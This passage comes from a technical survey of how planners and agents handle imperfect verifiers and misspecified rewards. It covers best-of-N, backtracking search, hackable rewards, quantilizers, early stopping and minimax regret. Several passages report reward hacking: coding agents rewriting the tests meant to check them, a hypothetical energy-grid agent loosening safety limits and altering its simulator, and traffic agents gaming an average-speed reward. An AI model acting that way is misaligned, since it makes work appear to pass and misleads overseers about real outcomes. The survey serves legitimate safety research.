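With the small reward model, best-of-N made the maths answers worse than a single random draw, and the pessimistic method prevented this. With the large one, best-of-N beat the pessimistic method on school maths by more than the margin of error. On one school maths question that Huang and colleagues examined, the large model scored the best right answers above every wrong answer, so a larger N could only help and pessimism was a disadvantage. The differences on the college questions are within the margin of error.

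Huang and colleagues also gave the pessimistic method an advantage by choosing its best penalty weight for each case while keeping N fixed. When they chose N well too, the methods performed about equally. They suggest this is because the answers were either right or wrong, the case in which best-of-N has its better bound. The methods might differ more on tasks with degrees of quality, such as proofs graded step by step.

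### Scores on single steps

Scoring only finished plans wastes most draws when good plans are rare. Suppose the reference policy builds a 100-step plan by choosing a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and a plan is valid only if it contains no c. The policy then produces a valid plan about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ draws.

A process verifier, which scores unfinished plans, can avoid this waste. In this example, the true value of an unfinished plan is the probability that the reference policy will complete it validly. If the planner has these exact values, it can choose each step with probability proportional to the step's reference probability times the value of the plan with that step added. It then never picks c, and it produces valid plans in the same proportions as the reference policy does.

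*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in the verifier's values can accumulate over the steps of a plan. Suppose the verifier overrates every unfinished plan that ends in *a* by 10%. The planner then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 steps, it chooses *a* about 2.4 extra times, which is half a standard deviation. Over 10,000 steps, it chooses *a* about 238 extra times, which is nearly five standard deviations, and the distribution of its output hardly overlaps with the intended one.

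All of those plans are valid, so the distortion matters only if the mix of plans matters. In another of their examples, the planner loses reward. Each step is 0 or 1, and the reward is the share of 1s. None of the verifier's values is wrong by more than a factor of two, but they lag one step behind, so they are the same for both choices at every step. The planner therefore chooses at random and earns 0.50 on average, while the intended policy earns 0.73. The values show whether the previous step was good, but a planner that only moves forward cannot use that information.

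#### Backtracking with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues solve both problems with VGB, a method that sometimes deletes the latest step. It treats all unfinished and finished plans as a tree and moves through it at random. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise it randomly chooses between adding a step and deleting the last one. The weight for adding a given step is the step's reference probability times the value of the extended plan, and the weight for deleting is the value of the current plan. It can't add steps to a finished plan. After a set number of moves it returns the plan it has reached, or starts again if that plan is unfinished.

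Suppose a plan can begin with A or B, equally likely under the reference policy, and each has a 50% chance of leading to its one valid completion. Each therefore has a true value of 0.5, but the verifier gives A 0.6 and B 0.3. A planner that only moves forward begins with A two thirds of the time. VGB also enters A twice as often as B, but it turns back from A 55% of the time and from B only 38% of the time. In the long run it spends equal time at the two valid plans, which is correct because the reference policy is equally likely to produce either one.

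This balance holds for any errors in the intermediate values. Each link's weight in the tree is the reference probability of the longer plan times that plan's estimated value, and VGB chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to their weights. In the long run, the walk spends time at each position in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A finished plan has one link, whose weight depends only on the plan's reference probability and final score. Errors in the intermediate values therefore affect how long the walk takes but not the proportions among finished plans.

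The main theorem assumes that the final scores are exact and that every intermediate value is within a factor of 1 + v of the truth. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each attempt at an H-step plan then takes H²·(1 + v)⁴ moves. An attempt may end at an unfinished plan, and getting a finished one takes about H attempts, so the total grows as H³. For H = 100 and small v, that is about a million moves. A planner that only moves forward takes 100 moves, and drawing whole plans takes 4 × 10¹⁷ draws. A known modification reduces the growth to H² by making the walk spend more time at finished plans.

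Learned verifiers rarely have an error limit that holds everywhere. A second theorem requires only that the ratio of estimated to true value and its inverse both average close to 1 over the intended policy's plans. It also doesn't assume that final scores are exact. But the number of moves grows as H⁵, and the theorem guarantees only that most of the intended policy's plans keep a reasonable share of their probability. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that some natural assumptions are too weak for any efficient method to work. One is that the average error is small on plans from the reference policy, which is close to what ordinary training provides.

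In experiments, VGB usually came closer to the intended distribution than a planner that only moves forward, but it needed more computation. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of test lengths fell from about 92 to 70, and two other measures hardly changed. To save time, these runs stopped at the first finished plan, which weakens the guarantee. In the example with A and B, VGB with this shortcut picks A's plan 59% of the time, compared with 67% for the forward planner and the correct rate of 50%.

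VGB corrects errors in the scores of unfinished plans but not in the final score. If the final score comes from a reward model, VGB samples accurately from the KL-penalised policy for that proxy reward, and the problem of heavy tails remains.

### When repeated sampling overtakes search

A more common use of process verifiers is beam search, which never backtracks. At each step, the program generates several continuations of every partial plan it has kept, scores them and keeps the few with the highest scores. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently and uses no verifier. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the finished solutions was right.

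The table shows beam search's lead, in percentage points, on competition maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter language model. An outcome verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a step verifier estimates whether the steps are correct.

| Difficulty | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
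|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search was ahead in every row when each method produced one solution, but behind in every row when each produced 32. The shortfall was generally larger on harder problems, the ones search is supposed to help with. Beam search generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept, so a lack of computation does not explain the shortfall.

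Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to the verifier. In 77% to 89% of the problems that search with the outcome verifier failed to solve, the program had generated a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but at some step the verifier ranked all such solutions too low to keep. Suppose this happens with a probability of 2% at each of ten steps, however many solutions the search keeps. The search then solves at most 82% of problems. With repeated sampling, if each independent draw is right 10% of the time, the chance that at least one draw is right passes 82% at the 17th draw and reaches 97% at the 32nd.

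Picking candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, raised the share of selection steps that kept a workable solution by up to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues did not test whether this method closes the gap for the whole search, or whether larger verifiers would.

Their measure also assumes that something can recognise the right solution among the 32. A proof checker or a set of program tests may do this. If the planner has to use an imperfect score to pick one solution, repeated sampling becomes best-of-N, with the regret described above.

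### How many attempts a verifier allows

Some planners generate plans until a verifier accepts one. Each attempt is another chance for an invalid plan to pass. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, bound this risk, focusing on robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If the verifier accepts an invalid plan with probability at most f, the chance of returning an invalid plan over q attempts is at most q·f, because each attempt adds at most f. With a false-acceptance rate of 0.001 and a tolerated failure rate of 0.05, the planner can make up to 0.05/0.001 = 50 attempts.

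The planner may also run out of attempts before the verifier accepts a plan. This risk depends on how many of the proposed plans are valid. The table assumes independent proposals and a verifier that accepts 90% of valid plans.

| Share of valid plans among proposals | Invalid plan returned within 50 attempts | No plan accepted in 50 attempts | Invalid plan returned with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
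| 10% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 61% | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 91% | 53% |

A limit of 50 attempts is sufficient to keep invalid plans below 5%, but not always necessary. In the first row, the planner would return an invalid plan only 1% of the time even with unlimited attempts, because it usually finds a valid one first. In the last row, the planner stays below 5% with the limit, but mostly by returning no plan.

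Long plans tend towards the case in the last row. If each of 200 steps goes right 95% of the time, only about 1 plan in 29,000 is valid. Finding an acceptable plan with 95% probability would then take about 95,000 independent attempts, far more than the certificate allows. Soh and Lim prove that the planner can stay within the limit if the share of valid plans grows by a constant factor with each attempt. If the share doubles each time, 18 attempts are enough. A planner might achieve such growth by checking partial plans and discarding every continuation of those that fail. If the share grows only as a fixed power of the number of attempts, the attempts required still increase exponentially with plan length.

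The doubling assumes that the verifier's false-acceptance rate stays below 0.001 for every invalid plan, whatever the planner has tried before. Developers normally measure an average rate on sample plans, which is enough as long as the planner keeps proposing plans of the same kind. But a planner that learns from the verifier's answers may move towards invalid plans that the verifier wrongly accepts. If the verifier always gives the same answer to the same plan, its false-acceptance rate on those plans is 1, and the certificate no longer allows even one attempt.

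## Rewards that leave out something important

Better data can correct many of a reward model's errors, but it can't fix a reward that leaves out a whole concern, such as the night-time noise that the delivery company's score ignores. A better planner may even increase the loss, because neglecting the missing concern often frees resources for what the reward counts.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a planner can raise a proxy reward without risk of lowering the true one. They call the two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, and unhackable if no such switch exists.

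In their main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a score of 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is really worth 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because switching to a plan that cleans more of the counted rooms can lose at most one uncounted room, the kitchen.

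Ignoring differences in value can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

Even these cases stop being safe if the robot can act randomly. In the earlier example, three rooms are worth 1 each and the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. Cleaning the attic and kitchen has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 2. If the robot instead cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 each and never cleans the kitchen, its expected proxy score rises to 1.2, but its expected true value falls to 1.2.

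Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result holds in every environment they consider.

The proof is short if the planner may toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. Suppose the true reward and the proxy are an unhackable pair and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. Suppose a third policy is 70% of the way from worst to best under the true reward but only 50% of the way under the proxy. Following the best policy with 60% probability and the worst policy otherwise scores higher than the third policy under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Unhackability rules out such conflicts, so every policy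 must have the same position on both scales, and the two rewards therefore rank all policies identically.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy. For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. But the proof constructs this proxy by adjusting the true reward until two policies have equal value, so the construction doesn't help a designer who lacks the true reward.

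Hackability does not measure how much a planner will lose. In the three-plan example from the first section, a proxy that undervalued plan C by 9 still led a perfect planner to the best plan, A. The proxy is hackable, though, because some changes of plan raise the score while lowering the true value. Choosing A 85% of the time and C otherwise has a true value of 8.8 and a score of 6.6. Switching from that mix to plan B raises the score to 8 but lowers the true value to 8. A planner that kept improving its score would still end at A, with no regret.

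Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It takes into account policies with a low score and a high true value, although a planner that maximises the score is unlikely to find them. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to also solve climate change.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, which Laidlaw and co-authors proposed in 2024. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Under this definition, the proxy that undervalues C is not hackable.

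The strict theorem still implies that a reward for a narrow task, such as keeping floors clean, can conflict with other things people value unless it also encodes those values or gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy itself before deployment.

### Trading away what the reward omits

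Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why concerns omitted from the reward often get worse, rather than staying the same while the planner improves everything else. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The reward counts only some of these attributes, and the planner keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

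If the planner settles in a final state, every attribute the reward omits must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the planner could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

Suppose the delivery company can trade units of quiet for units of speed, one for one. The first extra unit of speed is worth 5, the second 2.5, and each further unit half as much as the one before. Every unit of quiet is worth 1, but the reward counts only speed.

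| Units of quiet given up | Value of the speed gained | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 8.75 | +5.75 |
| 5 | 9.7 | +4.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | −10.0 |

At first the reward and the true value rise together, and someone who checked the results after three units would conclude that the reward works well. After that, each unit of quiet given up is worth more than the speed gained, but the reward still rises with every trade. If quiet can keep falling, the loss has no limit. If the street is as loud as it can get after losing 5 units of quiet, the company still ends 4.7 ahead.

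Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version: maximising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually brings the true value below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad overall, as it is when extra speed becomes less and less valuable. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. They also show that the first condition is necessary for such a guarantee.

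The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but users have limited attention to divide among them. When the reward counted only revenue and engagement, the true value rose at first and later dropped below its starting level. The same happened for every other pair of attributes.

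One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. The company's planner could then raise speed only by methods that create no extra noise, such as better routes, and every gain in the reward would be a real gain. This requires less knowledge than writing a complete reward, because a designer has to list the concerns but not weigh them against one another. However, it does not protect any concern missing from the list. Researchers have instead tried to limit a system's effect on the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

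They also show that regular updates to the reward can guarantee steady improvement if each version includes the attributes that currently matter most. The guarantee also requires that the planner not waste resources and that it change the world slowly enough for people to revise the reward in time.

### Evidence from agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when increasingly capable agents are trained on such rewards. The experiments predate today's language model agents and used small neural networks, each trained for a single simulated task. The tasks were traffic control, responding to a COVID outbreak, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks, with three kinds of error.

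| Error in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Right concerns, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different concerns or measures | 4 | 3 |
| Measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 |

The sample is far too small to estimate a general rate, but in it, wrong weights did less damage than omitting or replacing a concern. In four of the five failures, the true reward fell suddenly as the agents became more capable.

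One of these failures involved cars joining a motorway. The true objective included short journeys, but the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled join the traffic, while larger ones held them on the slip road, so the more numerous cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average journey, because the cars on the slip road were stuck.

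More capable agents sometimes did better on the true objective. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

Language model agents can also change the system that scores them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which coding agents rewrite the tests meant to check their programs. The requirement that the tests pass is a goal test, as defined in the first section. An agent that edits the tests satisfies this requirement exactly, possibly in very few steps, so a proof that its plan is short would still be valid. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to rewards that compress many concerns into one number. Different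 behaviours then receive the same score, and the agent tends towards the easiest one.

Cheating also makes agents' abilities hard to measure. Suppose an evaluator estimates the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which an agent succeeds half the time. If the agent cheats on many of the longer tasks, the estimate might be 10 hours when cheating counts as failure and 200 hours when it counts as success. Neither estimate measures how often the agent would cheat in ordinary use.

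### How much information a safe reward needs

A designer can usually correct a flaw like the motorway reward after seeing it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward would need to be safe from the start. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent can reduce outages by loosening the safety limits. It can then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could easily rule out any one such failure, but there may be too many to list.

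In the model, the true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sets a proxy reward before knowing which outcomes will be attainable. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The proxy's information about the true reward, measured in bits, cannot exceed the length of a fixed-length message from which someone could construct the proxy. For example, if a designer answers a million yes-or-no questions chosen without knowledge of the true reward, a proxy built from the answers contains at most a million bits of information about that reward.

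Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between the expected true rewards of two kinds of uninformed behaviour, and call anything below it catastrophic. In the first, a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and does little harm. In the second, a highly capable robot maximises a random reward and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

Even a reward that scores all outcomes equally is dangerous in this model, because the agent breaks ties by choosing from a fixed list of outcome distributions and then brings about the one it chose. A real planner that was indifferent between all outcomes might do nothing.

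#### The lower bound

Let t be the safety threshold and b the baseline. The baseline is the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward, plus half the standard deviation of that true reward. Let a be the attainability, the highest chance that a capable agent could produce any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. If the expected true reward is at least t, the proxy must contain at least

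(1/a) × [t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward.

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will be attainable, but the designer does not know which. The outcome that the proxy ranks highest in a typical group must then be reasonably safe. The expression in square brackets is the minimum information needed to raise the average quality of one such outcome from b to t, and the designer has to supply that much for each of the million groups.

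With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the expression is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the total is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a third of a megabyte, or roughly the size of a short novel in plain text.

This is only a lower bound, so a third of a megabyte may not be enough. The bound also does not show that a safe reward is impractical. Showing that would require a far smaller baseline.

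| Baseline | Bits per group | Minimum total for a million groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.29 megabytes |
| One in a million | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 | 21 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1.7 million | 208 gigabytes |

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. With a threshold of 0.5, the theorem requires a terabyte per group only if the baseline is as low as about 1 in 2^(16 trillion).

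Finding a safe outcome can also take far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes about seven bits, even if its full description fills a terabyte. The claim that the requirement is impossible to meet therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extremely rare among those an agent could aim for. That may be true of all possible sequences of camera images, most of which would look like noise, but it is much less clear for the outcomes of running an energy grid.

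#### Independent rewards

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout in March is bad would give no information about whether one in April is bad. People and neural networks generalise from one case to another, so they need far less information than this assumption implies.

Marklund and colleagues give a partial answer with a second theorem. They divide outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but a is now the agent's highest achievable chance of reaching any one cell. They argue that this chance may be as small as before. If each action has only one possible result, and the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a cell or none of them, then reaching a cell is no easier than reaching one outcome in it.

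The bound depends heavily on that last condition. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, and each is attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. At least one outcome in a given cell is then attainable 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to under 4. A broad category such as "the hospital keeps its power" includes many detailed outcomes, at least one of which will usually be attainable. Real cases probably lie between these extremes, and the theorem does not determine where.

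The bound also depends on the reward being final. A designer who can revise the reward later, or answer the agent's questions, does not have to prepare for every possible environment.

#### A little optimisation can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. The agent starts with the uninformed policies that have the highest expected true reward and chooses among them at random. It then shifts its choice towards policies with a high proxy return, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from the original distribution. The optimisation pressure is the weight of the proxy relative to the penalty.

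The theorem applies if some of the original policies may turn out to be better than others. In that case, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a positive level of pressure at which the agent does better on average than any uninformed policy. Under slight pressure, the true return changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy return across the original policies. A proxy that is only weakly related to the true reward can therefore help at first.

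Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 500 are really worth 0.6, 499 are worth 0.4, and the proxy scores all 999 correctly. The last plan is a disaster worth −1, but the proxy gives it the highest score, 1.

| Optimisation pressure | Expected true value | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 8.8% |
| 20 | −0.77 | 85% |

The gain is small, and the safe range is narrow. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but gives no method for finding them and no lower bound on the gain.

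### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimisation, called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those experienced people would make. It ranks the plans by the proxy and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, instead of taking the highest-scoring plan.

The quantilizer either excludes a plan or makes it at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore also at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. For example, if q = 0.01 and the trusted distribution carries a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 100.

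The table applies a quantilizer to the same 1,000 plans.

| Fraction q | Chance of the disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trusted distribution) | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.44 |
| 0.001 (the highest score) | 100% | −1.00 |

The disaster has the highest score, so its probability reaches the limit in every row. Even so, drawing from the top half gives nearly all the available benefit.

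The guarantee requires no assumption about the proxy. It also covers harms that nobody thought to write down, because it depends only on how often plans drawn from the trusted distribution cause them. Best-of-N has a similar property, since it makes no plan more than N times as likely as it is under the distribution being sampled. The chi-squared penalty from the previous section limits the average of this ratio instead of its maximum.

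However, someone has to know the base harm. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one trusted plan in 10,000 leads to a disaster requires a record of about 30,000 such plans with no disasters. Even a long record may be misleading if the people who carried out those plans stopped when they noticed trouble, because an agent would carry out the same plan to the end.

The limit also applies only to a single complete plan. Over 1,000 plans with an expected harm of 0.01 each, the total may reach 10. A planner that draws separately from the top half at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely, so the base harm of 0.0001 would give no useful limit.

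The constraint that makes a quantilizer safe also makes it unlikely to choose unusual solutions. If the trusted distribution produces a brilliant plan once in a billion draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in ten million. The guarantee limits harm but does not bound regret relative to the best plan, which may be far better than anything the trusted people would normally do.

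### Early stopping

A planner can also optimise the proxy but stop before the true return begins to fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The researchers optimised flawed rewards in many small simulated tasks, including grids and random networks of states, and the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

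Their explanation uses the geometry behind STARC distances, where each policy is a point and each reward is a direction of improvement. If the true and proxy directions are less than 90 degrees apart, a move along the proxy direction raises both returns. Eventually the planner reaches the edge of the set of possible policies and has to turn and follow the edge. The new direction still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return.

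Suppose the designer knows that the proxy and true rewards are at most 30 degrees apart. If the next move is 50 degrees from the proxy direction, it is at most 80 degrees from the true direction, so it still improves the true return. A later move at 70 degrees from the proxy direction could be 100 degrees from the true direction and lower the true return, so the planner stops before making it. In general, the planner stops when the angle between the next move and the proxy direction, plus the largest possible angle between the rewards, exceeds 90 degrees.

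Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents the decline. If each successive move raises the proxy return by less per unit of distance, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true return of all the policies the planner passes through. In their experiments, the rule prevented every decline.

The rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of task. It has to stop as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. About four fifths of the original experiments had no decline, so stopping early could not have improved their results. The rule makes most sense where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

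It also needs a correct limit on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the method used to learn the reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. But experts who judge delivery routes only by time and fuel would also overlook the noise at the hospital, so they would find almost no difference between the two rewards. If the limit is too small, the planner may do as badly as one that never stops early.

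Maier, Maier and David (2025) object in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful. The stopping rule does not need that exact point, but it needs the limit on the angle, and a designer who has overlooked a concern will struggle to set one. Watching for a decline instead is not fully reliable, because several true rewards in the experiments of Pan and colleagues fell suddenly as networks became larger, so tests on a smaller network might have given no warning.

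Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. Their objection applies to that proposal too, since whoever sets the limit cannot be sure it is low enough to prevent harm.

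## Planning when several rewards remain possible

Quantilizers and early stopping limit how hard a planner pursues a single flawed reward. A planner can also keep several candidate rewards and look for a plan that does reasonably well under all of them. The candidates might be different readings of an instruction, or all the rewards that fit the answers someone has given so far.

### Three ways to choose a plan

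Suppose a planner has two plans and two candidate rewards.

| Plan | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Lowest value | Regret under reward 1 | Regret under reward 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the planner can assign probabilities to the rewards, it can choose the plan with the highest expected value. With equal probabilities, A has an expected value of 5.5 and B has 3. A's expected value remains higher as long as the probability of reward 1 is above 1/7. This rule gives no worst-case bound, and the quality of the chosen plan depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

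The other two rules need only the set of possible rewards. Maximin selects the plan with the highest worst-case value, which is B. Minimax regret selects the plan with the lowest worst-case regret, which is A. Compared with A, B yields 6 less under reward 1 and 1 more under reward 2. Choosing at random can reduce the worst-case expected regret further. A planner that takes A with probability 6/7 and B otherwise has an expected regret of 6/7, or about 0.86, under both rewards.

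Maximin also depends on each reward's zero point, which is arbitrary for a learned reward. Adding 10 to both plans' values under reward 2 changes neither the preference between the plans nor the regrets, but the lowest values become 10 for A and 4 for B, so maximin switches to A.

Minimax regret also has weaknesses. It requires the candidate rewards to be measured in a common unit, because multiplying reward 2 by 10 raises A's largest regret to 10 and makes B the better choice. Adding a plan that isn't chosen can also change which of the other plans is chosen. Suppose a plan C is worth 0 under reward 1 and 9 under reward 2. The largest regrets are then 8 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C, so a planner that must pick one plan switches from A to B.

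### Computing a minimax-regret policy

A realistic problem has infinitely many candidate rewards and too many policies to list. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier gave a method for such problems in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and transition probabilities. Like the analysis of STARC distances, their method describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so a fixed policy's return is linear in the rewards.

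The method treats planning as a game against an adversary that picks the reward. One program finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a short list of rewards. Another searches the whole set of possible rewards for the one under which that policy has the most regret, and adds it to the list. The table shows this process for plans A and B, starting from an empty list and an arbitrary choice of B.

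| Round | Policy | Largest regret over the list | Largest regret over the whole set | Reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | 6 | Reward 1 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1 | Reward 2 |
| 3 | A with probability 6/7, otherwise B | 0.86 | 0.86 | None |

The third column is a lower bound on the smallest achievable worst-case regret, because it ignores some rewards. The fourth is an upper bound. When the bounds are equal, the policy minimizes worst-case regret. If the user stops earlier, the gap between them still limits how far the policy is from optimal, as in an anytime search.

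Finding the worst reward takes the most computation. It needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, and Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting these variables take fractional values, which is much faster and gave an average error in the computed regret of well under 10%. But this method can miss the worst reward, so the regret it computes is only a lower bound and does not certify the policy.

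*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) shows how to do much of the computation in advance. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one candidate reward. The adversary always compares the planner's policy with one of these, so once a program has listed them all, it can replace the hard search with a small, easy calculation for each. The length of the list depends mostly on how many numbers it takes to specify the reward. The table gives averages for problems with 64 states.

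| Numbers that specify the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies may be enough. In problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. A guarantee also requires the list's shortfall, which is the most that the best policy on the list can lose to the true optimum under any candidate reward. Adding the shortfall to the computed regret gives an upper bound on the true regret. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier later gave an algorithm that computes the shortfall after adding each policy.

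### Matching an expert

Sometimes nobody can write down even a range for each reward, but someone can demonstrate the task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The candidate set contains every reward of this form.

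A policy's return is then the weighted sum of its feature totals, which are the expected discounted amounts of each feature it collects. Suppose an expert driver's totals are 12 for speed and 6 for quiet, and a program finds a policy with totals of 11.7 and 6.4. The distance between the two pairs of totals is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two returns differ by at most this distance times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is at most 1. So whatever the weights are, the program's policy has a return at most 0.5 below the expert's.

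To find such a policy, the program looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy computed so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and repeats. When the margin falls below the permitted distance e, some random mixture of the policies has totals within e of the expert's. This guarantee holds even if the program never learns the true weights.

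The expert's totals are estimated from demonstrations. With 10 features and a discount factor of 0.95, the theorem requires about 48,000 demonstrations to guarantee a return within 1 of the expert's with 95% confidence. With 100 features, it requires about 660,000.

#### Doing better than the expert

Matching the expert also means copying the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this when the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. They choose the policy that improves most on the expert under the worst possible nonnegative feature weights. If the expert's totals on two features are 5 and 5 and another policy's are 7 and 6, that policy is better by at least 1 for any such weights that add up to 1. The best policy's worst-case improvement is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as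 well as the expert.

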